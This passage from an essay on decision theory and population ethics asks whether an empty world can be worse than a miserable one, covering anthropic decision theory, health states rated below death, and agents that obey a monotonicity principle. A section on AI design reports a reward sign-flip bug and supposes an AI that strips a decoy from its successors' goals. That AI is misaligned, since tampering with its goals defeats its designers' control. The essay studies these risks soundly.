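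This answer makes the case consistent but also weakens it. A son who works through the family history should start to doubt that his father had the same problem and used the same theory. His doubt lowers the chance that refusing would have prevented his existence. Once that chance falls below 2/3, functional decision theory recommends refusing even if never existing has a loss of 1, so the two theories no longer disagree.

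A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* raised the deeper objection that the man already exists. The commenter added that the man could at most care about how many possible versions of the world contain him, which is arguably a matter of preference. Heighn responded that the son's decision procedure runs once in the father and perhaps again in the son, depending on what it recommends, so the son can't assume he exists while he is deciding. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* rejects this reasoning altogether, arguing that once an agent is in a situation, only the utility of the act matters, not which kind of agent does better on average.

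The two sides also average over different groups. Imagine 1,000 possible sons whose families all refuse. About 900 never exist, and the other 100 have good lives, with a loss of 0.1 each. If the families all have children, 1,000 sons exist, with a loss of 0.7 each. If we average only over the sons who exist, refusing has the lower loss, 0.1 against 0.7, whatever N is. If we include those who never exist, the result depends on N. Schwarz is right that the followers of functional decision theory have worse lives, but that comparison leaves out the sons who never exist. An agent that discards the cases in which it dies and rescales the rest makes the same kind of comparison, so it ignores the risk of death. Leaving out the unborn is easier to defend, since they lose nothing they ever had, but it is a judgement about never existing and needs its own argument.

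A physicalist agent would agree with Heighn about the method, because it doesn't treat its own existence as given when it compares policies. It might still refuse to have children. Suppose the father and son are robots that run the same program. The father's life is then one of the agent's experienced histories, so the universe contains the agent even if the father refuses. If he refuses, he has a good life, and the universe's loss, which is set by its best-off copy, is 0.1. If both have children, both are miserable and the loss is 0.7. The loss for never existing matters only if the father follows the same theory but runs a different program, because refusing could then leave the universe without any copy of the son.

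### Selfish agents who might not have been created

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers agents that don't control whether they exist but have to allow for worlds where they don't exist. In one example, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person created can buy a coupon for x pounds that pays one pound if the coin landed tails, but can't tell whether there is another person.

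Philosophers disagree about whether such a person should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong avoids the question by using only the coin's original probabilities, the fact that identical people make identical decisions, and the way each person values the others. If they want the largest total gain for everyone, buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so they should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If they want the largest average gain, tails counts only once. Buying is then worth 1/2 − x, and they should pay up to 1/2.

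For selfish people, the answer depends on what they mean by "I". Armstrong calls the two people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that if the coin lands heads, the incubator is equally likely to create either one. The table gives Sleeping Beauty's gain from buying the coupon under two definitions of selfishness.

| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
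| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she should pay | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular body. If only Snow White exists, Beauty counts herself as absent, and the outcome has a value of 0. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has exactly the same mind. She counts herself as absent only if nobody exists.

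An earlier version of the paper gave selfish people a single price, 1/2. Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argued that they should pay 2/3. In Beluga's argument, a gnome waits in each of the two rooms before the coin toss and adopts the goals of any person who appears there. There are four equally likely combinations of room and coin, and a person appears in the gnome's room in three of them. In two of those three, the coin has landed tails, so the gnome advises its person to pay up to 2/3. A selfish person has the same goals as the gnome and no more information, and Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore the advice.

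The gnome's advice becomes less reliable if the people want the largest total gain. A commenter in the same discussion traces the problem to the gnome whose room stays empty. If that gnome doesn't care what happens to the person in the other room, the calculation leaves out a quarter of the cases, and buying is worth −x/4 + (1 − x). The highest price worth paying is then 4/5. If the gnome does care, it subtracts another x/4, and the price falls to 2/3. An agent that wants the best total for everyone therefore makes a mistake if it assigns one fixed value to all the worlds where it is absent, because the people in those worlds also buy the coupon and lose their money.

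Beluga also presented the opposing case, speaking as an egoist who doesn't identify with whoever might have been in her room if the toss had gone differently, and who would pay only 1/2. The commenter replied that such an egoist would raise her price to 2/3 on learning which room she was in, even though the room doesn't affect the payoff. Armstrong, who took part in the discussion, began to suspect that this was another version of the problem of personal identity. The 2017 version of his paper keeps both answers and concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that could change their definition of it would have a motive to.

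A gap like the one in Definition 3.1 also came up in the discussion. Maximizing the average gain requires dividing by the number of people, so a world with nobody in it has a value of 0/0. Beluga proposed setting it to 0. The commenter explains that the constant for the worlds without her cancels here, but would matter if people could influence their own existence.

A small change to the incubator shows how much. Suppose it can predict what the people it creates would do, and after heads it creates nobody if they would buy the coupon. Let c be the value, in pounds, that a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty assigns to never existing, where 0 is the value of existing without a coupon. If she is disposed to buy, she gets c with probability 1/2 and 1 − x with probability 1/2. If she is disposed to refuse, she gets c with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Buying is better if

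x < 1 + c/2.

If c = 0, she should buy the coupon at any price below the pound it might pay, since everyone who buys it wins. If c = −1, she should pay no more than 50 pence. If she considers never existing as bad as losing two pounds, she has no reason to take the coupon even for free.

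## Can a world be worse than nothing?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different population sizes. It needs a number for a world that contains nobody, just as Sleeping Beauty needed one for worlds that don't contain her. Its theories start from each person's lifetime welfare, which is positive if the life is good for the person living it and negative if it is bad.

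### Three worlds and four theories

Suppose one world is empty, a second contains ten people, each with welfare +5, and a third contains ten people, each with welfare −5. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. Negative utilitarianism counts only what is bad. A mild version adds up the welfare of people whose lives are bad overall, and a strict version adds up all suffering, including the suffering in good lives. For the strict version, suppose each good life contains 8 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, and each bad life the reverse.

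The table gives the loss of each world.

| Theory | Empty world | Ten people at +5 | Ten people at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Average | 0/0 | −5 | 5 |
| Critical level of 1 | 0 | −40 | 60 |
| Critical level of 6 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| Negative, bad lives only | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Negative, all suffering | 0 | 30 | 80 |

Every theory that assigns a loss to the empty world ranks it above the world of bad lives, a ranking the monotonicity principle would rule out. The theories differ in how they rank the world of good lives. Under both negative views, no world can have a loss below 0, so none ranks above the empty world, though a world of good lives can tie with it under the mild version.

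The average view again gives 0/0 for a world with nobody in it. Beluga's repair, setting it to 0, is only a convention. The average view would also allow a loss of 10, which would make the empty world worse than ten people at −5. Oddly, under the convention of 0, if we remove those ten people one at a time, the loss stays at 5 until the last one goes, and then drops to 0. Adding ten people at −3 to the original ten would lower the loss from 5 to 4, although it would only add misery.

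Changing the critical level also shifts the loss of every outcome except one, the empty world. Raising it by 1 adds 10 to the loss of each ten-person world and nothing to the loss of the empty one. Where we set the zero of welfare therefore determines which worlds are worse than nothing.

Supporters of a critical level want to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, 5,001 people with a welfare of 0.01 each are better than ten people at 5, because their total welfare is 50.01 rather than 50. With a critical level of 1, each of these barely good lives adds 0.99 to the loss, so their world has a loss of about 4,951 and is far worse than nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) object to such verdicts in *The Value of Existence* because adding these lives makes the world worse without making it worse for anyone.

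Even the zeros in the first column are open to question. A sum with no terms is 0 by mathematical convention, but Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, suggests that a population without members may not have zero value. He compares it to a life that lasts no time, which is not a neutral life because it is not a life. If so, someone who values worlds impersonally might have to leave the empty world unranked.

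### Can never existing be better or worse for someone?

The philosopher John Broome denies that it makes sense to compare someone's life with her never existing, even though it seems natural to say that the ten people at −5 would have been better off if they had never existed. Suppose that never existing would be better for one of these people than her life. Then if she had never existed, that would have been better for her. But there would have been no "her" for anything to be better for, so the supposition must be false. The same argument shows that a good life can't be better for someone than never existing.

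Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the second step. On their account, "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so we can refer to them whether or not they come about, but a person exists only if she lives. The comparison can therefore be true if she lives, but not if she never does. So never existing can be better for her than the life she has, even though it would not have been better for her if she had never existed.

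They also propose a test in which each person has a guardian angel who cares only about that person. If the angel had to choose between a life at −5 and no life, it would prefer, for that person's sake, that she not exist. It can prefer this without working out how well off she would be if she didn't exist.

Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, accepts that a life can be good or bad for the person who lives it, but denies that it can be better or worse for her than non-existence. He has also defended the principle that if one outcome is better for someone than another, the first would still be better for her if it came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have to give up this general principle. They restrict it to outcomes that both contain the person, and suggest that the general version seems right only because we usually compare outcomes of that kind. On their view, whether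 a comparison is true depends on which of the two worlds is actual. *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022) defends the possibility of comparing existence with non-existence more broadly, arguing that the metaphysical argument against it proves too much.

One could avoid this dependence by giving people who never exist a welfare of 0. Melinda Roberts argues that a woman who never exists has no properties, and that having none amounts to zero welfare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that having zero welfare would itself be a property. In *Well-Being without Being*, Carlson and Johansson (2017) raise a similar objection to Neil Feit, who assigns every person a welfare of 0 wherever she doesn't exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2014), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, also hold that never existing can be worse for a potential person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz read them as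 treating persons as abstract objects, and reply that such objects have no bodies and can't be happy or sad.

Bader denies this for a different reason than Broome. He thinks that "better for her" compares two lives a person could have, and non-existence is not a life. Non-existence also contains no pleasure, pain or anything else that could give it a value, so Bader writes in *The asymmetry* that it "lacks value rather than having zero value".

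The best reply to Bader is that his first premise assumes what he has to show. If the comparison is between states of affairs, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz maintain, it doesn't need a second life. The guardian angel's preference also has a basis in fact, which is the pain in the life it would spare her. *Glad to be alive* (2023) offers another diagnosis, that two alternatives may each contain their own standard for comparing them, but non-existence contains none. It argues that there can still be true comparisons for a person who exists.

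Bader anticipates part of this reply. He argues that even if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, their version is too weak for a theory that ranks worlds entirely by what is good for the people in them, because the comparison holds only if the person exists.

### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar accepts comparisons with non-existence and concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument rests on four judgements.

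| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad |

Benatar's view implies that a life with 100 units of pleasure and one pinprick is worse than never existing. Never existing has the advantage of avoiding the pinprick, but the pleasure gives existing no advantage, because nobody is deprived if it is absent. The 100 units therefore can't make up for the pinprick. On this view, an empty world is better than any world whose inhabitants feel any pain, however happy they are.

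*Existence vs Non-existence* (2017) objects to the whole right-hand column because, if nobody exists, there is no qualitative value, and so nothing to compare with the left-hand column. According to Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence*, Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to appreciate it. But if the absence of pain can be good without benefiting anyone, Benatar needs a reason why the absence of pleasure can't be bad without depriving anyone.

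His main reason is the widely shared moral judgement that we have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. In the table, avoiding the misery is good but missing the happiness isn't bad, which would explain this judgement.

Bader explains the same judgement without giving non-existence any value. Suppose a life lasts five years and has a welfare of −1 each year, for a total of −5. Half of that life would total −2.5, and a quarter of it −1.25. However short the life is, a shorter one would be better, and the limit of this series is no life at all. Someone who could choose any length would therefore choose not to create the life. Bader argues that our choices should be consistent with this one even if the shorter lives aren't available. A happy life gets worse as we shorten it, so this reason doesn't count against creating one. Nothing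 counts in favour of creating it either, since existing isn't better than not existing.

The explanation also gives zero welfare a meaning. A life is worth not living if ending sooner would have been better, however soon it ended. We can therefore locate zero by comparing lives with each other.

### Why a bad world can still be worse than an empty one

Bader's account gives us a reason not to create the ten people at −5, but it doesn't rank their world against the empty one, because he compares only worlds with equal numbers of people. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"* treats this lack of a ranking as a decisive objection. It seems obvious that creating one person who is tortured for his whole life is worse than creating nobody. An agent that minimizes expected loss also needs to rank such worlds against the empty one.

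One can rank the two worlds impersonally, and Bader acknowledges that they could be comparable in this way even if neither is better for anyone. Only the world with ten people in misery contains something bad. Nobody has to enjoy the absence of misery for the empty world to be better in this sense, just as a valley without a landslide is safer than one with a landslide even if nobody lives there. Bader objects that impersonal theories value quantities of happiness instead of people, and treat people as mere containers for happiness.

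His doubt about the empty world remains, but an impersonal theory can answer it. If we add a hermit with a welfare of 0 to both worlds, neither is empty, and the world with one inhabitant is clearly better than the world with eleven. Since the hermit's life adds nothing to either world, it would be strange if the theory could rank these two but not the originals.

Worlds can also be ranked by whether they are better for people. Many philosophers find it plausible that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz test this principle with a choice between two futures. In one, the present population is followed by people with excellent lives, and in the other by the same number of different people with hellish lives. If nobody's existence can be better or worse for them than non-existence, neither future is better for anyone, so the principle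 wrongly implies that the blissful one isn't better. Bader can avoid this result because his theory compares populations of the same size regardless of who is in them.

If the alternative to the hellish future is that nobody follows the present population, the two futures no longer contain the same number of people. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the original principle also fails here, because if nobody does follow, the people who would have suffered don't exist, and the actual outcome is better for no one. They therefore adopt a wider principle from Nils Holtug, that one outcome can be better than another if it *would* be better for someone who would exist if either of them came about. If the world with ten people at −5 came about, never existing would be better for each of them, so the empty world can rank above it.

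The same reasoning makes a world of good lives better than nothing, but it also brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that in one world, ten people each have a welfare of 5. In a second world, those ten have 5.1 and another 10,000 people have 0.01. Everyone who would exist in either world is better off in the second. In a third world, all 10,010 people have 0.02. Total welfare rises from 151 to about 200 and everyone is equal, so the third world seems at least as good as the second. If so, a crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten people with good lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave open whether we should accept this or question one of the steps.

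*Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores a view that would stop the argument at its first step: a bad life is worse for a person than not existing, but a good life is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to not existing. This fits a doubt raised in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* about whether anything can be bad if it is bad for no one. Since a world of misery is bad for the people in it and an empty world is bad for nobody, it takes fewer assumptions to claim that some worlds are worse than nothing than to claim that some are better. However, an agent with this view can't put a number on the gap between a good world and the empty one, so it can't calculate how much risk of the empty world to accept for a chance of the good one.

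### Health states that people rank below death

Health economists often use the EQ-5D questionnaire to find out how people value different states of health. It describes a person's health in five respects: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version each has five levels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A national value set, based on interviews with members of the public, gives every state a number on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

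The interviewers use a method called time trade-off, in which they ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a certain state. If the answer is 7, the state has a value of 0.7. This doesn't work for a state that someone considers worse than death, because even 0 years in full health, which means dying immediately, would be better than ten years in that state.

Interviewers then add a lead time of ten years in full health before the ten years in the bad state. If a respondent considers this as good as *x* years in full health followed by death, the value *h* of the state follows from

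10 + 10h = x, so h = (x − 10)/10.

A respondent who answers 4 would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state has a value of −0.6. The lowest possible answer is 0, which gives −1.

The table shows the value of the worst of the 3,125 states in six national value sets from 2016 to 2019.

| Value set | Value of the worst state |
|---|---|
| Japan | −0.025 |
| England | −0.285 |
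| United States | −0.573 |
| Germany | −0.661 |
| Ireland | −0.974 |
| Taiwan | −1.026 |

All six numbers are below 0, but they differ too much to be treated as measurements of one quantity. The spread may partly reflect different attitudes to death and partly different statistical methods. Taiwan's number is lower than any answer a respondent could give, because it comes from a statistical model fitted to the answers.

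The method also affects how many states fall below 0. An older British value set, for a version of the questionnaire with three levels and 243 states, rated about a third of the states worse than death, compared with about 5 per cent in the English set in the table. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, advised against using the English set because of concerns about the data.

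The older interviews measured bad states differently. Respondents divided ten years between full health and the bad state so that the whole period was exactly as good as dying at once. With *x* healthy years, the value of the state is −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs nine healthy years to make up for one bad year gives the state a value of −9. Researchers didn't want a few such answers to dominate the average, so they used −x/10 instead, which turns −9 into −0.9 and −1 into −0.5, and left values above 0 unchanged. A rescaled value of −0.5 therefore means that a bad year cancels a whole healthy year, not half of one.

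Lead time avoids this rescaling, but a respondent who gives up all ten healthy years might have given up more if they could, and the answer can depend on how long the lead time is. The formula also assumes that ten years in a state are ten times as bad as one, although some people would put up with severe pain for a month but not for a decade. Some respondents refuse for religious reasons to trade away any life. Most respondents are imagining the state, and patients who live with an illness tend to rate their health higher than the public would.

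Despite these problems, the interviews are good evidence that many people don't consider death the worst thing that could happen to them. A loss function that makes death the worst outcome for everyone contradicts these people's stated preferences.

But the interviews compare different endings of one life, and the respondent has already lived part of it. Suppose someone has 60 years in full health and then ten years at −0.6. Dying at 60 would have been better for her, since the last ten years reduce the total from 60 to 54. The whole life is still very good, and ten people with such lives would make a world far better than nothing on the total view. A whole life of ten years in the same state would total −6. Even then, we would need one of the theories in the first table to calculate a world's loss from the value of that life.

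### Keeping the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that early AI systems with general abilities at or above human level should not know which worlds, if any, are worse than nothing, even though this knowledge might seem to help them avoid such worlds. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone. EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* defines the corresponding catastrophe as one that also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. Yudkowsky wants designers to stay far from any design that could cause such a catastrophe.

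He worries that a small error could turn a system with a complete description of human values into one that pursues their opposite. Suppose a good world has a loss of −50, extinction 0 and a world of misery 50. If a fault reverses the signs, misery has the lowest loss and the system pursues it. If the system had never distinguished misery from extinction, both would have a loss of 0, and the reversed system would have no reason to prefer misery to extinction. An extortionist would also learn less from such a system, because its goals wouldn't show which threat was worst.

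Sign errors do happen. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes OpenAI's account of a language model whose reward changed sign when programmers reorganised the code. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the penalty that kept the model's language natural. The model therefore wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which its human raters had been told to mark lowest. The bug had turned the output that the raters' instructions identified as worst into the model's goal. The case shows how a sign error can do this, but it gives little evidence of how likely such a fault would be to go unnoticed in a system capable of doing great harm.

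A designer could try to protect the system with a decoy, by giving the highest loss to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. A system with reversed signs would then fill the universe with these papers. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the system would realise that nobody would ever make the papers if its own goals didn't single them out. It would then have a reason to remove the decoy from the goals of its successors. A better decoy would be an event that nobody cares about but that would happen occasionally anyway. The designer would have to make its loss small enough that the system didn't neglect everything else to prevent it.

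Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI system information about which outcomes are worse than death. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". It would not try to learn human values in general, since a full account of what people value also identifies what they would hate most.

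He doesn't think designers could keep the same distance from extinction. Any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, and most simple goals would kill everyone as a side effect. Far fewer goals would lead to outcomes worse than extinction, because a system has to single those outcomes out. Designers should therefore find it easier to keep a wide margin around them.

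The margin still has a drawback. Suppose the system must choose between certain extinction and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the good world and a 99 per cent chance of the world of misery.

| Losses used | Certain extinction | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Misery has a loss of 50 | 0 | 49 |
| Misery has the same loss as extinction | 0 | −0.5 |

The system would choose extinction with the full set of losses, but with the shortened set it would take the gamble, however small the chance of the good world. A reader of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of Yudkowsky's essay, made the same point about a single patient. If a severely ill person begged for death, the system would refuse as long as there was any chance that he might enjoy life again. The reader added that the size of the problem depends on how often such choices arise.

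A second reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, we have to compare it with being in pain. The common label partly answers this doubt, because it hides only the differences among the worst outcomes. Applied to the health values, it would replace every negative number with 0. The system could still learn that a state worth 0.7 is better than one worth 0.2, but it would assign no benefit to a drug that raised a patient from −0.6 to −0.1. Its operators would have to recognise the benefit themselves and tell it to give the drug.

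## Can a physicalist agent prefer nothing to a bad world?

Total and negative utilitarians rank an empty world above one full of miserable lives, and many people would rather die than spend ten years in the worst states of health. An agent that obeys the monotonicity principle can never prefer an empty universe to a miserable one. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since humans can apparently hold such a preference without contradicting themselves. They suggested several ways to accept the principle, and Kosoy added more in the discussion below their essay. In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory that drops the principle, using mathematics Kosoy had worked out.

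### Humans may not be physicalist agents

Kosoy and Appel considered this the most plausible reply. The principle applies to agents that give their own viewpoint no special status, and humans didn't need to evolve that way. People took many centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special, and Kosoy suggests this is also why science developed so late. So the theory could be right for AI systems even if it doesn't describe people.

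To describe human preferences, we would need a theory of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. It might have to specify which of several copies a person should expect to be. Suppose a universe runs two copies of someone, one with a good life (loss 0) and one with a terrible life (loss 1). Kosoy and Appel's formula for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy, so it assigns the universe a loss of 0. A person who thinks she is equally likely to be either copy has an expected loss of 0.5. If she assigns a loss of 0.4 to never existing, she would prefer that neither copy existed.

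This fits preferences about one's own future better than preferences about other people. Someone can believe that her mind is a computation with no special place in the universe and still think a universe of tortured strangers is worse than an empty one, since her judgment doesn't depend on which of the strangers she might turn out to be.

The reply also leaves a practical problem, because an AI that serves people would have to represent preferences that its own theory excludes. In informal notes, Kosoy proposes a "transcartesian" agent, which treats its user, rather than itself, as privileged. Each of its hypotheses must specify what the user does and observes, and the loss can depend on that history in any way. A designer can therefore give the user's death a lower loss than a painful life. However, the agent again needs bridge rules, this time for the user's senses, so it might come to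 believe that the user lives in a simulation. Kosoy argues that the user would find the same hypothesis compelling, so the two wouldn't disagree.

In a hybrid version, the loss also depends on which computations run, but that part still has to obey the principle. So if the user's history stays the same, adding miserable strangers whom the user never observes can't increase the loss.

Kosoy also mentions a stranger variant, in which humans who thought for long enough would rightly conclude that a simulator or deity had made their world. The simulator would itself be a physicalist agent. This might explain why humans reason as they do, but it gives them no reason to rank an empty universe below a miserable one.

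### The chance that death is not final

An agent has never died before, so its experience can't rule out an afterlife. Unless it starts out certain that death is final, it gives an afterlife some probability. Kosoy and Appel point out that the agent then prefers dying to the worst possible outcome. Final death has the highest loss, so the chance of even an unpleasant afterlife can only lower the expected loss of dying.

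Suppose final death has a loss of 1, a life of pain 0.9 and an afterlife 0.2. If the probability of an afterlife is *p*, dying has an expected loss of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p.

This is below 0.9 if p is above 1/8, so an agent with these losses prefers death to a life of pain only if it thinks the probability of an afterlife is above 12.5 per cent.

Kosoy and Appel suggest that we could reinterpret people who prefer death as having beliefs biased against death being final. People's choices alone can't refute this, because a low loss for death can lead to the same choice as a high probability of an afterlife. But people also give reasons for their choices. A patient who is convinced that death is the end may still ask to die because he wants the pain to stop, not because he hopes for something better. The reinterpretation also predicts that he would want to keep living if he became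 more certain that nothing follows death.

Kosoy and Appel reason similarly about non-selfish agents. Someone who prefers an empty universe to a world of misery would have to suspect that something better might follow the destruction of everything. That is even further from the reason people give, which is that the misery would stop.

### A universe with limited room

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so any observer can reach only a finite part of it. Kosoy infers that the universe can run only a limited number of computations. A computation the agent doesn't care about then makes the outcome worse, because it takes the place of one the agent wants. She adds that a physicalist should not find this limit surprising, because infinite universes tend to run every possible computation, so an agent's choices hardly matter in them.

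Suppose a universe has room for ten people, and the agent's loss is 10 minus the number of happy people.

| Who lives in the universe | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ten happy people | 0 |
| Six happy people and four miserable people | 4 |
| Six happy people and four unused places | 4 |
| Ten miserable people | 10 |
| Nobody | 10 |

The agent has a reason to replace a miserable person with a happy one, so it will often act as if misery were bad. But it treats a person in torment the same as an unused place. If it can't create anyone happy, it gains nothing by emptying a universe of ten miserable people, so limited room doesn't give it the preference for an empty universe over a miserable one that the principle excludes.

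### Hell and the best-off copy

Kosoy's strangest suggestion is that people are confused when they think hell would be worse than death. Perhaps people in hell have no conscious experiences, or perhaps everyone has a "dead copy" as well as a living one, and a person's experience passes to the dead copy when something worse than death happens to the living one. Kosoy finds this fairly natural if only the best-off future copy matters.

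If the dead copy has a loss of 0.5 and the tortured copy 0.9, the universe has the lower loss, 0.5. No torture can then be worse than death, but only because nobody feels the torture that would otherwise be worse. The victim would still scream, remember the pain and beg not to go through it again. If none of this is evidence of suffering, we have no more reason to rescue a torture victim than to rescue a corpse, which is harder to accept than the monotonicity principle itself.

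### Accepting the principle

Kosoy and Appel's last option is to endorse the principle and its odd consequences. A commenter on Kosoy's later review of the essay offered an argument that would support this option. According to the commenter, evolution gave people an intense drive to avoid certain kinds of suffering because our ancestors faced some dangers that could have reduced their chance of leaving descendants to almost zero. The commenter sees the wish not to exist as a side effect of this drive, and claims that an evolutionary process that could build brains with unlimited computing power would never produce that wish.

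The commenter didn't claim much confidence in this argument. Even if it is right about where the wish comes from, it doesn't show that the wish is a mistake, since evolution also produced the fear of death. It hardly applies to people who judge a world of suffering strangers worse than nothing, because they aren't trying to escape their own pain.

In the review, Kosoy called the apparent conflict between the principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. But she had found no new problems, and the theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. She also conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds would eventually converge to this type of agent. If both the conjecture and the principle were true, no sufficiently advanced mind would prefer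 an empty universe to a miserable one.

### How much harm could the principle do?

Kosoy and Appel estimated how badly an AI system would serve people if it obeyed the principle. In their toy model, the user's loss depends on the history of a cellular automaton. The system learns this loss function but minimizes a version of it that obeys the principle, which they construct with their formula for goals outside the agent.

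They argue that the result would be close to the best one for the user in all probable scenarios, but they identify two possible errors. First, the system may choose wrongly between everything being destroyed and an even worse future. They say that if those are the only options left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. Second, the system may create several disconnected worlds and ignore the bad ones, as in the compromise between Alice and Bob, but it usually has no incentive to do this. They expect milder problems with systems that don't have to learn the user's loss function, such as those based on imitating people.

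The first kind of error can also occur long before anything goes wrong. Suppose that, for the user, a good future has a loss of 0, an empty universe 0.5 and a world of misery 1. The system also assigns the empty universe a loss of 1, because the formula gives that universe the loss of the worst possible history.

| Plan | User's expected loss | System's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% good future, 10% empty universe | 0.05 | 0.10 |
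| 92% good future, 8% world of misery | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The user prefers the first plan, but the system chooses the second. Both plans will probably lead to a good future, but the system accepts an 8 per cent risk of misery to avoid a 10 per cent risk of emptiness. The harm therefore depends on how often the system has to trade one risk for the other, which could happen in many ordinary decisions about safety. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they could easily have overlooked some failures and that the question needs more careful analysis.

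### Hypotheses that can rule a program out

Kosoy and Appel had already noticed that the agent could easily escape the principle by keeping only those beliefs in which no more computations run than necessary. They didn't adopt this approach because the agent might have to readmit possibilities when it learned more, and they expected this to damage its ability to learn. Ogren's version adopts the approach and adds the steps needed to produce a coherent hypothesis.

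It begins with a new definition. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution on pairs (γ, α) that meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to pairs in which γ is in α.
2. It passes the bridge transform's replacement test. For any rule s, if we replace γ with s(γ) in every pair and delete the pairs in which s(γ) is not in α, the hypothesis also contains what remains.

Suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3. If a hypothesis allows (1, {1, 2, 3}), nothing in the physical world distinguishes the three, so the hypothesis must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). But it can allow (1, {1}) without allowing 2 or 3 at all, because the physical world then depends on 1 being correct. In Ogren's example, an agent can't know that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it.

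The second condition also applies to programs that control other programs. Suppose a technician runs program Q if and only if program P outputs 0. Then P has to run too. If it didn't, some α would contain universes with both outputs of P, so we could change P's output without changing α. But α determines whether Q runs, so Q would run for both outputs or for neither, which contradicts the technician's rule. Ogren proves this in general, and adds that P may run only in part if it has more than two possible outputs.

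In the original theory, a hypothesis that allowed a pair (γ, α) also had to allow every smaller α that contained γ. Ogren's definition doesn't require this, so a hypothesis can now give all its weight to the empty universe. If we mix two hypotheses with fixed probabilities, or keep only the contributions they share, we still get a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren regards such regularities as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

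### The conservative bridge transform

An agent must turn its belief about programs and physics, Θ, into one of these hypotheses. The liberal bridge transform, Br(Θ), allows too many possibilities, so Ogren ranks them by what he calls the information order. A triple (γ, α, x) is below (γ, α′, x) if α is a subset of α′, so fewer computations run as we move up. One contribution is below another if we can turn the first into the second by moving weight to higher triples or adding weight.

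The conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), then takes four steps:

1. Work out Br(Θ).
2. Keep only its maximal contributions, which we can't raise any further without leaving Br(Θ).
3. Apply every replacement rule s to these, delete the triples in which s(γ) is not in α, and collect the results.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of what we have collected, and every contribution with smaller weights.

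The second step removes the monotonicity principle, and the last two steps make the result a computationalist hypothesis once we forget the physical states. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must.

For the unplugged lamp, the liberal version allows both (0, {0, 1}, dark), where the program doesn't run, and (0, {0}, dark), where it does. The second triple is below the first, so the conservative version drops it, and the agent becomes certain that the program isn't running. If the lamp works, the agent remains certain that the program runs.

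With the unreliable lamp, the liberal version allows any probability between 0.5 and 1 that the program runs. The conservative version allows only 0.5, the minimum that the lamp's behaviour requires. The table gives the expected losses if the universe has a loss of 0.5 without the program, 0.1 with a pleasant program and 0.9 with a miserable one.

| Lamp | Pleasant program, either version | Miserable program, liberal version | Miserable program, conservative version |
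|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugged | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unreliable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reliable | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two versions give the same result for the pleasant program because the worst case is that it runs as little as possible. For the miserable program, only the conservative version gives the agent a reason to make it less likely to run.

### The caretaker's choices after the repair

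The same change affects the caretaker of the red and green rooms. The table adds the losses it acts on with the conservative version.

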